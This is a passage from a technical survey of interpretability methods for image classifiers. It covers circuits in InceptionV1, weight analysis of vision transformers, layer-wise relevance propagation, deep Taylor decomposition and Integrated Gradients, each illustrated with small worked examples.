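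The size of a hidden weight is partly arbitrary. If we double all the weights going into a ReLU unit, including its constant, and halve all the weights coming out, the network still computes the same function. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore first tries to understand the units and then the weights that connect them.

A small example shows what the first step adds. Suppose a unit in the second layer receives input from three kinds of line detector, at a left, a middle and a right position:

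| Input unit | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects / | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Detects – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detects \ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

We need the first column to see that the unit detects arches. An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat one in the middle and a falling one on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A flat line all the way across scores 1, and a valley scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

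### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues applied this approach to InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories. In one of its early layers, ten units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These units receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer.

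A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier curve detector to each later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the earlier detector excites the later one when it finds a piece of curve anywhere along the right path. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the path are negative. The arch detector above works the same way.

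The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the later unit, so understanding one detector is largely enough to understand the rest. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for symmetries like this. If a whole network is equivariant, meaning that transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, then some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The theorem requires the parameters to be identifiable in a technical sense, which researchers have proved for many networks but only conjectured for others. It also applies to exact symmetry, whereas InceptionV1's curve detectors are approximate copies of each other.

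The interpretation depends on these units being curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in detail in *Curve Detectors*, mostly on a single unit, 3b:379. It activates for about 11% of image patches. Many of the patches that activate it most are pictures of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers drew artificial curves with varying orientation and curvature, and found some that raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles activated the unit less, but the activation increased as the researchers rounded the corner.

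Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. However, strong activations are rare, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed, and some visualisations of what had excited the unit showed such curves. This explanation is plausible, but the visualisations came from the same network, so they are not an independent check on the labels.

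Changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves that a person would barely notice could shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the unit only approximately.

In the most demanding check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand. *Curve Circuits* describes how they set the weights of a small network to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's units did, over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It is less certain that the algorithm accounts for everything InceptionV1's units do, because they also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

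The small weights are a general problem. Researchers usually examine only the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the rest. The vision networks in this section are dense, and Voss and colleagues hoped that sparse networks, which have far fewer connections, would make the problem easier. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this idea for language models. Its automated test found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in models trained to have few such weights, but not in ordinary dense models.

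### Cars stored among dogs

Deeper in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars. It has positive weights from window detectors near the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors near the bottom. For each position, Voss and colleagues generated an image that would strongly excite the combination of inputs specified by the weights there. The images showed windows above wheels, which confirmed the layout.

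The weights connect the car detector to several units in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs, and no unit in that layer is devoted to cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units. Dogs and cars rarely appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two was present.

Superposition produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and generated images show all three separately rather than a shared feature. Such units make weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

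The problem of the lamp and the wall can then recur inside the network. Suppose one unit responds to cars and dogs and another to dogs alone:

p = car + dog

q = dog

A later unit can detect cars by computing p − q. Its weight of −1 from the dog unit only removes the dog part of p, so p − q still equals the car signal when a car and a dog appear together. A reader who saw only that weight might wrongly conclude that the network treats dogs as evidence against cars.

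One response is to analyse combinations of units that have a single meaning, or other better alternatives to individual units. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to find such combinations. Another response is to find all the connections that matter for a category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* did this for many categories and found that the share of circuitry they had in common ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Some categories evidently use nearly separate connections, while others rely mostly on connections that serve several purposes.

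### Paths through several layers

Many units are connected through intermediate layers. Voss and colleagues summarise such a path with "expanded weights", which they compute by multiplying the weight matrices along it and either leaving out the ReLUs or replacing them with linear functions. The curve detectors' five-by-five weight grids are an example. InceptionV1 passes the signal through a narrow layer on the way to these detectors, so the grids combine two steps and ignore the ReLU between them.

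Expanding the weights sometimes simplifies the explanation. One unit in the same layer as the curve detectors receives input from several units that distinguish black and white from colour. Its direct weights are hard to summarise, but expanding them one layer further back shows that the unit responds when colour is absent from the centre of its field of view.

Ignoring the ReLU can also hide real effects. In the two-pixel network, one path gives the pixels weights of (1, −1) and the other gives them (−1, 1). The expanded weights are their sum, (0, 0), so neither pixel appears to affect the score, although both do. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites these units in some contexts and inhibits them in others, and the two effects cancel in the expanded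 weights.

A different kind of layer avoids the problem. *Bilinear Decomposition* describes layers that multiply two weighted sums together and have no ReLU. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weights of those products can be calculated without any images. A bilinear version of the two-pixel network could compute

(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

It scores 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 describe its behaviour for every possible image. This helps only if engineers choose such layers before training, so it does not help with a standard network like InceptionV1.

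### Weights of vision transformers

Vision transformers are now a standard alternative to convolutional networks. They cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a vector, and update the vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between patches. For a given image, a head computes how much information each patch should receive from every other patch. It also multiplies the patch vectors by a fixed value-output matrix, which determines what kind of information the head can pass on.

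Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, analyse these matrices directly using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. For example, suppose a head multiplies vectors of two numbers by a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Both numbers in the output are twice the first input number, and the second input number has no effect. The decomposition gives one input direction, (1, 0), one output direction, (0.71, 0.71), and a strength of 2.83.

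Gentile and colleagues study a version of CLIP, a model trained to give photographs and their captions similar vectors. Because images and text share one space, words can describe the output directions. Their algorithm starts with the concept whose vector is most similar to a direction, then adds concepts that account for what remains of the direction and are similar in meaning to those already chosen. The algorithm requires no photographs. They applied it to the last four layers of a 24-layer model, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. It gave the strongest direction of one head the descriptions "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and that of another "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

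Working without photographs avoids one source of bias, but the results show only what a head can contribute. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that how much it contributes for a given image depends on the patches and the attention between them. The directions are also ambiguous, as eigenfaces are. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, but the reversed direction would be described in different words because the concepts in a description can only be added together.

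Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, combine weights with data. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of a vision transformer using units that are rarely active, which makes them easier to interpret. They compute the weight between two of these units, or concepts, by multiplying the transcoder's learned weights along the paths that connect them. Some pairs of concepts have large weights but are hardly ever active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both concepts are active in the same image.

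To test the result, they picked 50 ImageNet classes at random and found the ten earlier concepts with the largest weights for each class. They then replaced the activations of those concepts with their averages and measured the transformer's accuracy. They repeated the test with concepts chosen in other ways, on CLIP, DINO (which learned without labels) and an ordinary supervised transformer.

| How they chose the ten concepts | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
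|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Weights multiplied by joint activity | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined measure found the most important concepts in all three models. The effect is large for CLIP and the supervised transformer but smaller for DINO. Replacing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

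Chen and colleagues describe their weights as independent of the input and the resulting map as the model's "world knowledge". The weights stay fixed from image to image, but they belong to the transcoder, which was trained on ImageNet photographs and only approximates the original model. The joint activity also comes from a collection of images, so the same transformer could yield a different map with different photographs.

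## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing one prediction among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's score for one image among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for neural networks and for an older type of classifier that counts small visual patterns.

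For a linear classifier, each pixel's share of the score is its value times its weight. A deep network has no such obvious division, so LRP builds one layer by layer. There are many ways to do this, and some give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### From the score back to the pixels

The network first classifies the image, and LRP records every activation. The score for the category of interest becomes the relevance of the output unit. A backward pass then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, until the relevance reaches the pixels. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

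If no relevance appears or disappears on the way, every layer has the same total:

score = Σ Rₖ (last hidden layer) = … = Σ Rᵢ (pixels)

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation condition rather than by a particular formula. The condition is too weak to ensure that a heatmap reveals anything about the network. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that we could satisfy it by dividing the score equally among all pixels, or by giving all of it to the first pixel.

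A more informative rule considers how much each input contributed. If unit j has activation aⱼ and its connection to unit k has weight wⱼₖ, it contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to unit k. The basic rule, or LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ, where zₖ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

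h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

score = h₁ + 2h₂

For the image (1, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the score is 5. The first hidden unit contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes 2, so these are their relevances. The pixels contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. They contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, which add up to 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. In total, the first pixel gets 1 + 4 = 5 and the second gets 2 − 2 = 0.

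Another common rule ignores negative contributions. Under this rule, h₁ still passes back 1 and 2, but all of h₂'s relevance goes to the first pixel, so the pixels now get 3 and 2. Both heatmaps add up to 5, so we cannot use conservation to decide which one to believe.

Removing the pixels doesn't show which division is right either, because the pixels interact and the result depends on which one we remove first. If we set the first pixel to zero, the score falls from 5 to 2, and setting the second to zero as well removes the remaining 2, which gives (3, 2). If we start with the second pixel, the score stays at 5 and then falls to 0 when we remove the first, which gives (5, 0). The two rules happen to divide the joint effect in these same two ways.

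### Why different layers get different rules

The basic rule divides by the sum of the contributions, so it can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 2 and −1.9, the rule passes back 40 and −38.

The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

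With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 20 and −19. They add up to 1, so half of the unit's relevance is lost. Bach and colleagues compared ε values of 0.01 and 100 on photographs, and the larger value gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance.

The gamma rule keeps the total and gives extra weight to positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule if the inputs are not negative. Another rule, the flat rule, divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the first layer of the small network and the basic rule to the output.

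| Rule in the first layer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), the basic rule usually gives a noisy heatmap when applied to the whole network, so people generally use it only in the upper layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in intermediate layers and a special rule for pixels near the input.

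The rule used near the output keeps negative weights because they help to separate one category from others. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a rule that discards negative weights in every layer tends to give nearly the same heatmap for both. In layers closer to the input, each unit's relevance passes through many small positive and negative contributions, and favouring the positive ones suppresses the noise.

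Pixels need their own rule because some ways of coding brightness give them negative values, which ReLU activations never have. A pixel coded as zero also gets no relevance from any of the first four rules in the table, even if its darkness was important to the prediction. Bach and colleagues avoided this in their handwritten-digit experiments by coding white as −1 and black as 1, so that blank areas could also receive relevance.

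The best combination depends on the network. The positive-only rule is a special case of a rule that multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only setting was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet (called InceptionV1 in the previous section). *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) states that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

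### The basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums), the basic rule gives the same heatmap as multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. This multiplication is a much simpler calculation.

To see why, write each unit's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. Substituting this into the basic rule gives

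cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ (aₖ / zₖ) cₖ

An active ReLU unit without a bias has aₖ = zₖ, so the fraction is 1. An inactive unit has no relevance to pass back. The factor cⱼ is therefore the sum of wⱼₖcₖ over the active units, which is the chain rule for the gradient. In the small network, the gradient is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the first pixel and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 for the second. Multiplying by the pixel values of 1 and 2 gives (5, 0) again.

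If the network has biases, Bach and colleagues include each unit's bias in its sum. The pixel scores still equal gradient times input, but they no longer add up to the output because part of the relevance goes to the biases.

The equivalence explains much of the noise, since gradients in a ReLU network can jump when a unit switches on or off. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the jump with a network that returns the brighter of two pixels:

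max(x₁, x₂) = ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The basic rule gives (3, 0) for the image (3, 2.9) but (0, 3) for the almost identical image (2.9, 3). The positive-only rule gives (1.55, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.55), so its heatmap changes as little as the image does. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* treats this continuity as a mark of a good explanation. However, the network's output for (3, 2.9) equals the value of the first pixel, and the positive-only heatmap assigns almost half of that output to the second.

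*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes relevance propagation as "a smooth variant of the chain rule". The other rules can be seen as ways of choosing how much to smooth it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among the original rules was mainly heuristic. They looked for a justification in Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a linear one. Take a reference image x̃ for which the score is zero. Each pixel's relevance is then the gradient at x̃ times the difference between the pixel's value in the real image and in the reference:

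Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Ideally, the reference is the same photograph without the object. If the object is a building, the difference between the two images contains only the building, so the trees around it get no relevance. But finding such an image for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Bach and colleagues add that the search can end at an image that a person can't distinguish from the original, which would make the heatmap uninformative.

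Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each unit separately. In the small network, the relevance of h₂ is 2h₂, or 4x₁ − x₂ while the unit is active. At the image (1, 2) this equals 2. The expansion needs a nearby point where it equals zero, but there are many such points, and each choice gives a different rule.

| Rule | Reference point for h₂ | Share of pixel 1 | Share of pixel 2 |
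|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| Positive-only | (0.5, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Squared weights | (0.53, 2.12) | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Bounded pixels, brightness from 0 to 3 | (0.6, 2.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The positive-only rule reduces only the inputs that excite the unit, so it leaves the second pixel at 2 and lowers the first to 0.5, where 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0. The squared-weights rule takes the nearest point where the unit's output is zero, even if that point is not a possible input. The bounded rule, usually written zᴮ, darkens the pixels that excite the unit and brightens those that inhibit it, within the permitted range. It gives the second pixel a positive share because that pixel could have been brighter, which would have inhibited the unit more. This is the special pixel rule that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used near the input.

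The derivation shows that choosing a formula, which can look arbitrary, amounts to choosing a reference point for comparison, much as choosing what zero stands for did with the linear classifier in the first section. The reference point can differ between neurons, so the method doesn't compare the photograph with a single alternative image. Under the positive-only rule, for example, the reference point is (0.5, 2) for h₂ but (0, 0) for h₁.

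The justification assumes, among other things, that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive factor that stays constant while the layer below changes. This is exactly true in the small network, because the factors are the output weights 1 and 2. In deeper networks the factor depends on the image. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* argues that it is still approximately constant, because two nested sums dilute the effect of any one activation. This argument is plausible, but it does not bound the error.

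Biases must also be zero or negative so that a reference point exists. A unit such as ReLU(x₁ + 1) has none, because it never reaches zero for a non-negative input. Montavon and colleagues enforced this constraint when training their one-layer test network, but most networks that people want to explain have some positive biases.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) objects that the reference point must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. Outside that region, the gradient at the reference may be largely unrelated to the gradient at the image, and nothing bounds the approximation error. A reference point in the same region is easy to find for a single unit, but much harder to guarantee for the relevance of a unit halfway up a deep network, because that relevance depends on the state of many other units.

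Montavon and colleagues tested the method on images of two handwritten digits side by side. A network with 400 hidden units had to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit, between 4 and 9, was a distraction. All the methods they compared put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but heatmaps from squared gradients also highlighted the empty border, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large fraction of the relevance. Heatmaps from the squared-weights rule were blurred and did not quite line up with the digits. Those from the bounded rule were also blurred, but complete and well aligned. Both deep Taylor rules conserved relevance, as Montavon and colleagues had proved they must for this type of network.

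### Pixel flipping, an early test

Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to an existing network trained on ImageNet. The heatmap for a rooster highlighted its comb. The heatmap for a tabby cat highlighted its fur and the road beneath the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. The network may have partly relied on the road, or the heatmap may have been wrong. Looking at the heatmap cannot show which explanation is correct, so researchers began to test heatmaps by changing the image.

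Bach and colleagues started with handwritten digits and a network that was 99.2% accurate. They ranked the pixels by relevance and flipped them in order, turning black into white and white into black. On the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set, the score for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank, such as those in the gaps on the left of a 3, which distinguish it from an 8. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. A test that only checked whether the heatmap covered the digit would have wrongly counted the relevance of these gaps as a mistake.

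Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, and two collections of scenes called SUN397 and MIT Places. Following the heatmap's ranking, they replaced one region of 9 by 9 pixels at a time with random values. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

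AOPC = average over images of (1 / (L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. A larger AOPC means the score fell sooner. In the small network, removing the first pixel and then the second gives scores of 5, 2 and 0, and an AOPC of (0 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 2.67. The opposite order gives scores of 5, 5 and 0, and an AOPC of 1.67.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the setting with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution, an earlier method that projects activations back towards the pixels, came second. Heatmaps made from the size of the gradient came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues also compared how well the heatmaps compressed, because a good heatmap should contain little noise. On ImageNet, the average JPEG file was 13 KB for LRP, 18 KB for deconvolution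 and 22 KB for gradients. File size is weak evidence, though, because a blank heatmap would compress best.

The study was important because it replaced visual impressions with a measurement that anyone could repeat, but it is now mostly of historical interest as evidence for LRP. All five of its authors had helped to develop LRP, and they compared it with only two older methods. Random patches also make a photograph unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost evidence. The test also uses only the ranking of the pixels, so (5, 0) and (3, 2) get the same AOPC, even though (5, 0) gives the second pixel no relevance. Later researchers added other tests, such as randomising the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes.

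### Relevance through one concept at a time

A pixel's relevance can be zero because positive and negative relevances cancel. In the small network, the second pixel receives 2 through h₁ and −2 through h₂, but the heatmap shows only their sum, zero.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) separates the contributions of the two units. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all units except those of interest to zero. Keeping only h₁ gives the heatmap (1, 2), and keeping only h₂ gives (4, −2). The two heatmaps add up to (5, 0). If h₁ responded to fur and h₂ to ears, the first heatmap would show where fur supported the prediction, and the second where ears did. Each heatmap requires only one backward pass.

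The method still relies on LRP's rules, and with the positive-only rule the heatmap for h₂ would be (2, 0). Someone also has to find out what the units respond to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* assumes for simplicity that each filter encodes exactly one concept. This isn't true of units like InceptionV1's cat-and-car detector, whose heatmap may show a cat's face in one photograph and a car's bonnet in another.

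### Attention layers

The rules so far assume that a layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. A vision transformer also multiplies activations by each other. Its attention heads multiply vectors that carry the patches' content by attention weights, which set how much information passes between patches. Both the vectors and the attention weights depend on the photograph.

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the attention weight and 2 to the content. The total is 4, twice the output, so this calculation does not conserve relevance. One solution is to treat the attention weight as fixed and assign all the relevance to the content. Then the heatmap can show which patches supplied information, but not why the head attended to them.

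Early visualisations avoided the problem by displaying the attention weights themselves. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes how Chefer, Gur and Wolf instead assigned relevance with deep Taylor decomposition and carried it back through both the attention and the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Unlike a map of attention weights, the resulting explanation is specific to a particular category.

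Achtibat and colleagues proposed attention-aware LRP (AttnLRP) in 2024. It divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the attention weight and the content in the example get 1 each. It has a separate rule for the softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into attention weights that add up to one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the ordinary layers between a transformer's attention layers and used LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks.

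Papers now often build on AttnLRP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), on forecasting, uses a version that multiplies each input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score each input to models that process both images and text.

Dividing a product equally is still a convention, and the result can depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Attention involves products of this kind, because the raw scores behind the attention weights are themselves products of two vectors.

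Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses several gaps:

- Position: attention by itself ignores where patches are, so a vision transformer adds a code for each patch's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" and assigns relevance to these codes as well. If a patch's content contributed 3 and its position 1, a quarter of the relevance would belong to the position.
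- Implementation: *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software already builds to compute gradients. Its algorithm, DynamicLRP, works backwards through this graph, so engineers do not have to write a new version for each architecture.
- Conservation and cost: *HiLRP* (2026) seeks attributions for vision transformers that satisfy the conservation condition, using rules for the basic operations of attention. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to make the calculation cheaper.

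Restoring conservation is worthwhile because a heatmap whose values do not add up to the score has left out some of the evidence or added evidence that was not there. But a correct total does not show that the score has been divided correctly among the pixels, even when there are only two.

Leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures how much the score changes, provides a more independent check on LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where the two disagree. LRP can disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. In the small network, leave-one-out gives 3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. These add up to 3, while the score is 5, so no heatmap that conserves relevance could match them.

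### What users still have to choose

The user first decides which score to explain. Suppose the small network has a second category whose score is h₁, or 3. Under the basic rule, the heatmap for the first category's score is (5, 0). The difference between the two scores is 2h₂, and its heatmap is (4, −2). The second pixel seems irrelevant to why the first category scored 5, but it counts against that category when we ask why it beat the second. Bach and colleagues explained the scores from the last linear layer and left out the final step that turns them into probabilities, because that step makes each category's probability depend on all the scores.

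The user must also choose the rules and their settings, and decide how to treat biases, pooling and normalisation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends starting with the deep Taylor rules and changing them if the heatmaps are too diffuse or need to show negative relevance. If the results are still unsatisfactory, it suggests trying more rules and selecting the best by pixel flipping. Selecting by pixel flipping is better than picking the most attractive heatmap, which would favour plausibility over faithfulness. But anyone who does so needs a different test, or at least different images, to show that the chosen rules work.

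A heatmap's colours also depend on how its values are scaled. Software often divides each heatmap by its largest absolute value, so that the strongest pixel always has the brightest colour. A heatmap with values (5, 0) then looks identical to one with values (0.05, 0), so a photograph with almost no evidence for the category appears to contain a lot. Bach and colleagues found that using one scale for a whole set of images can represent the classifier's decisions better, because weak evidence then stays faint.

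## Gradients, class activation maps and occlusion: other explanations of one prediction

LRP divides a prediction's score among the pixels, using rules that the user chooses for each layer. Most other methods for explaining one prediction treat all or part of the network as a single function. Some measure how its output responds to small changes in the pixels, while others hide parts of the image and run the network again. These methods need fewer rules than LRP, but they measure different things, so two correctly computed heatmaps of the same prediction can look quite different.

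### Gradient maps

A gradient map displays each pixel's gradient without multiplying it by the pixel's value, so it shows how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps by approximating a network with a linear classifier in the neighbourhood of one image I₀:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

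The gradient w corresponds to a linear classifier's template, but it differs from image to image. Computing it takes one backward pass. A colour photograph has three gradient values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Their maps therefore show how sensitive the score is to a pixel, but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.

They expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet contest. With five guesses per photograph, the method failed on 46.4% of photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network that was not trained to locate objects, but locating an object is a different task from explaining the network's score.

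Sensitivity can also differ sharply from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single pixel:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel's brightness x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the pixel is blank on a gradient map, even though the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. The gradient is correct, since making the pixel slightly brighter or darker would not change the score. But most people who look at a heatmap want to know how much the pixel contributed to the score.

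Gradients are also noisy. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes one remedy, SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their gradients. This doesn't solve the problem of flat regions unless the added noise is large enough to reach beyond them, which in the example means pushing x below 1.

### Integrated Gradients

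Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the image x with a baseline image x′, usually a black one. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the one-pixel example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole score.

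The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the result. With five steps in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. This is 0.2 less than f(x) − f(x′), so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5%.

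For the small network in the previous section, with hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives (5, 0) for the image (1, 2). Gradient times input and LRP's basic rule give the same result. The network has no biases, so dimming the whole image leaves the same units active, and the gradient stays constant along the path. The three methods can differ when a network has biases, as the one-pixel function does.

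Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms. One of them, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. LRP violates this axiom. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose, because someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its score may want the heatmap to reflect the network's internal steps.

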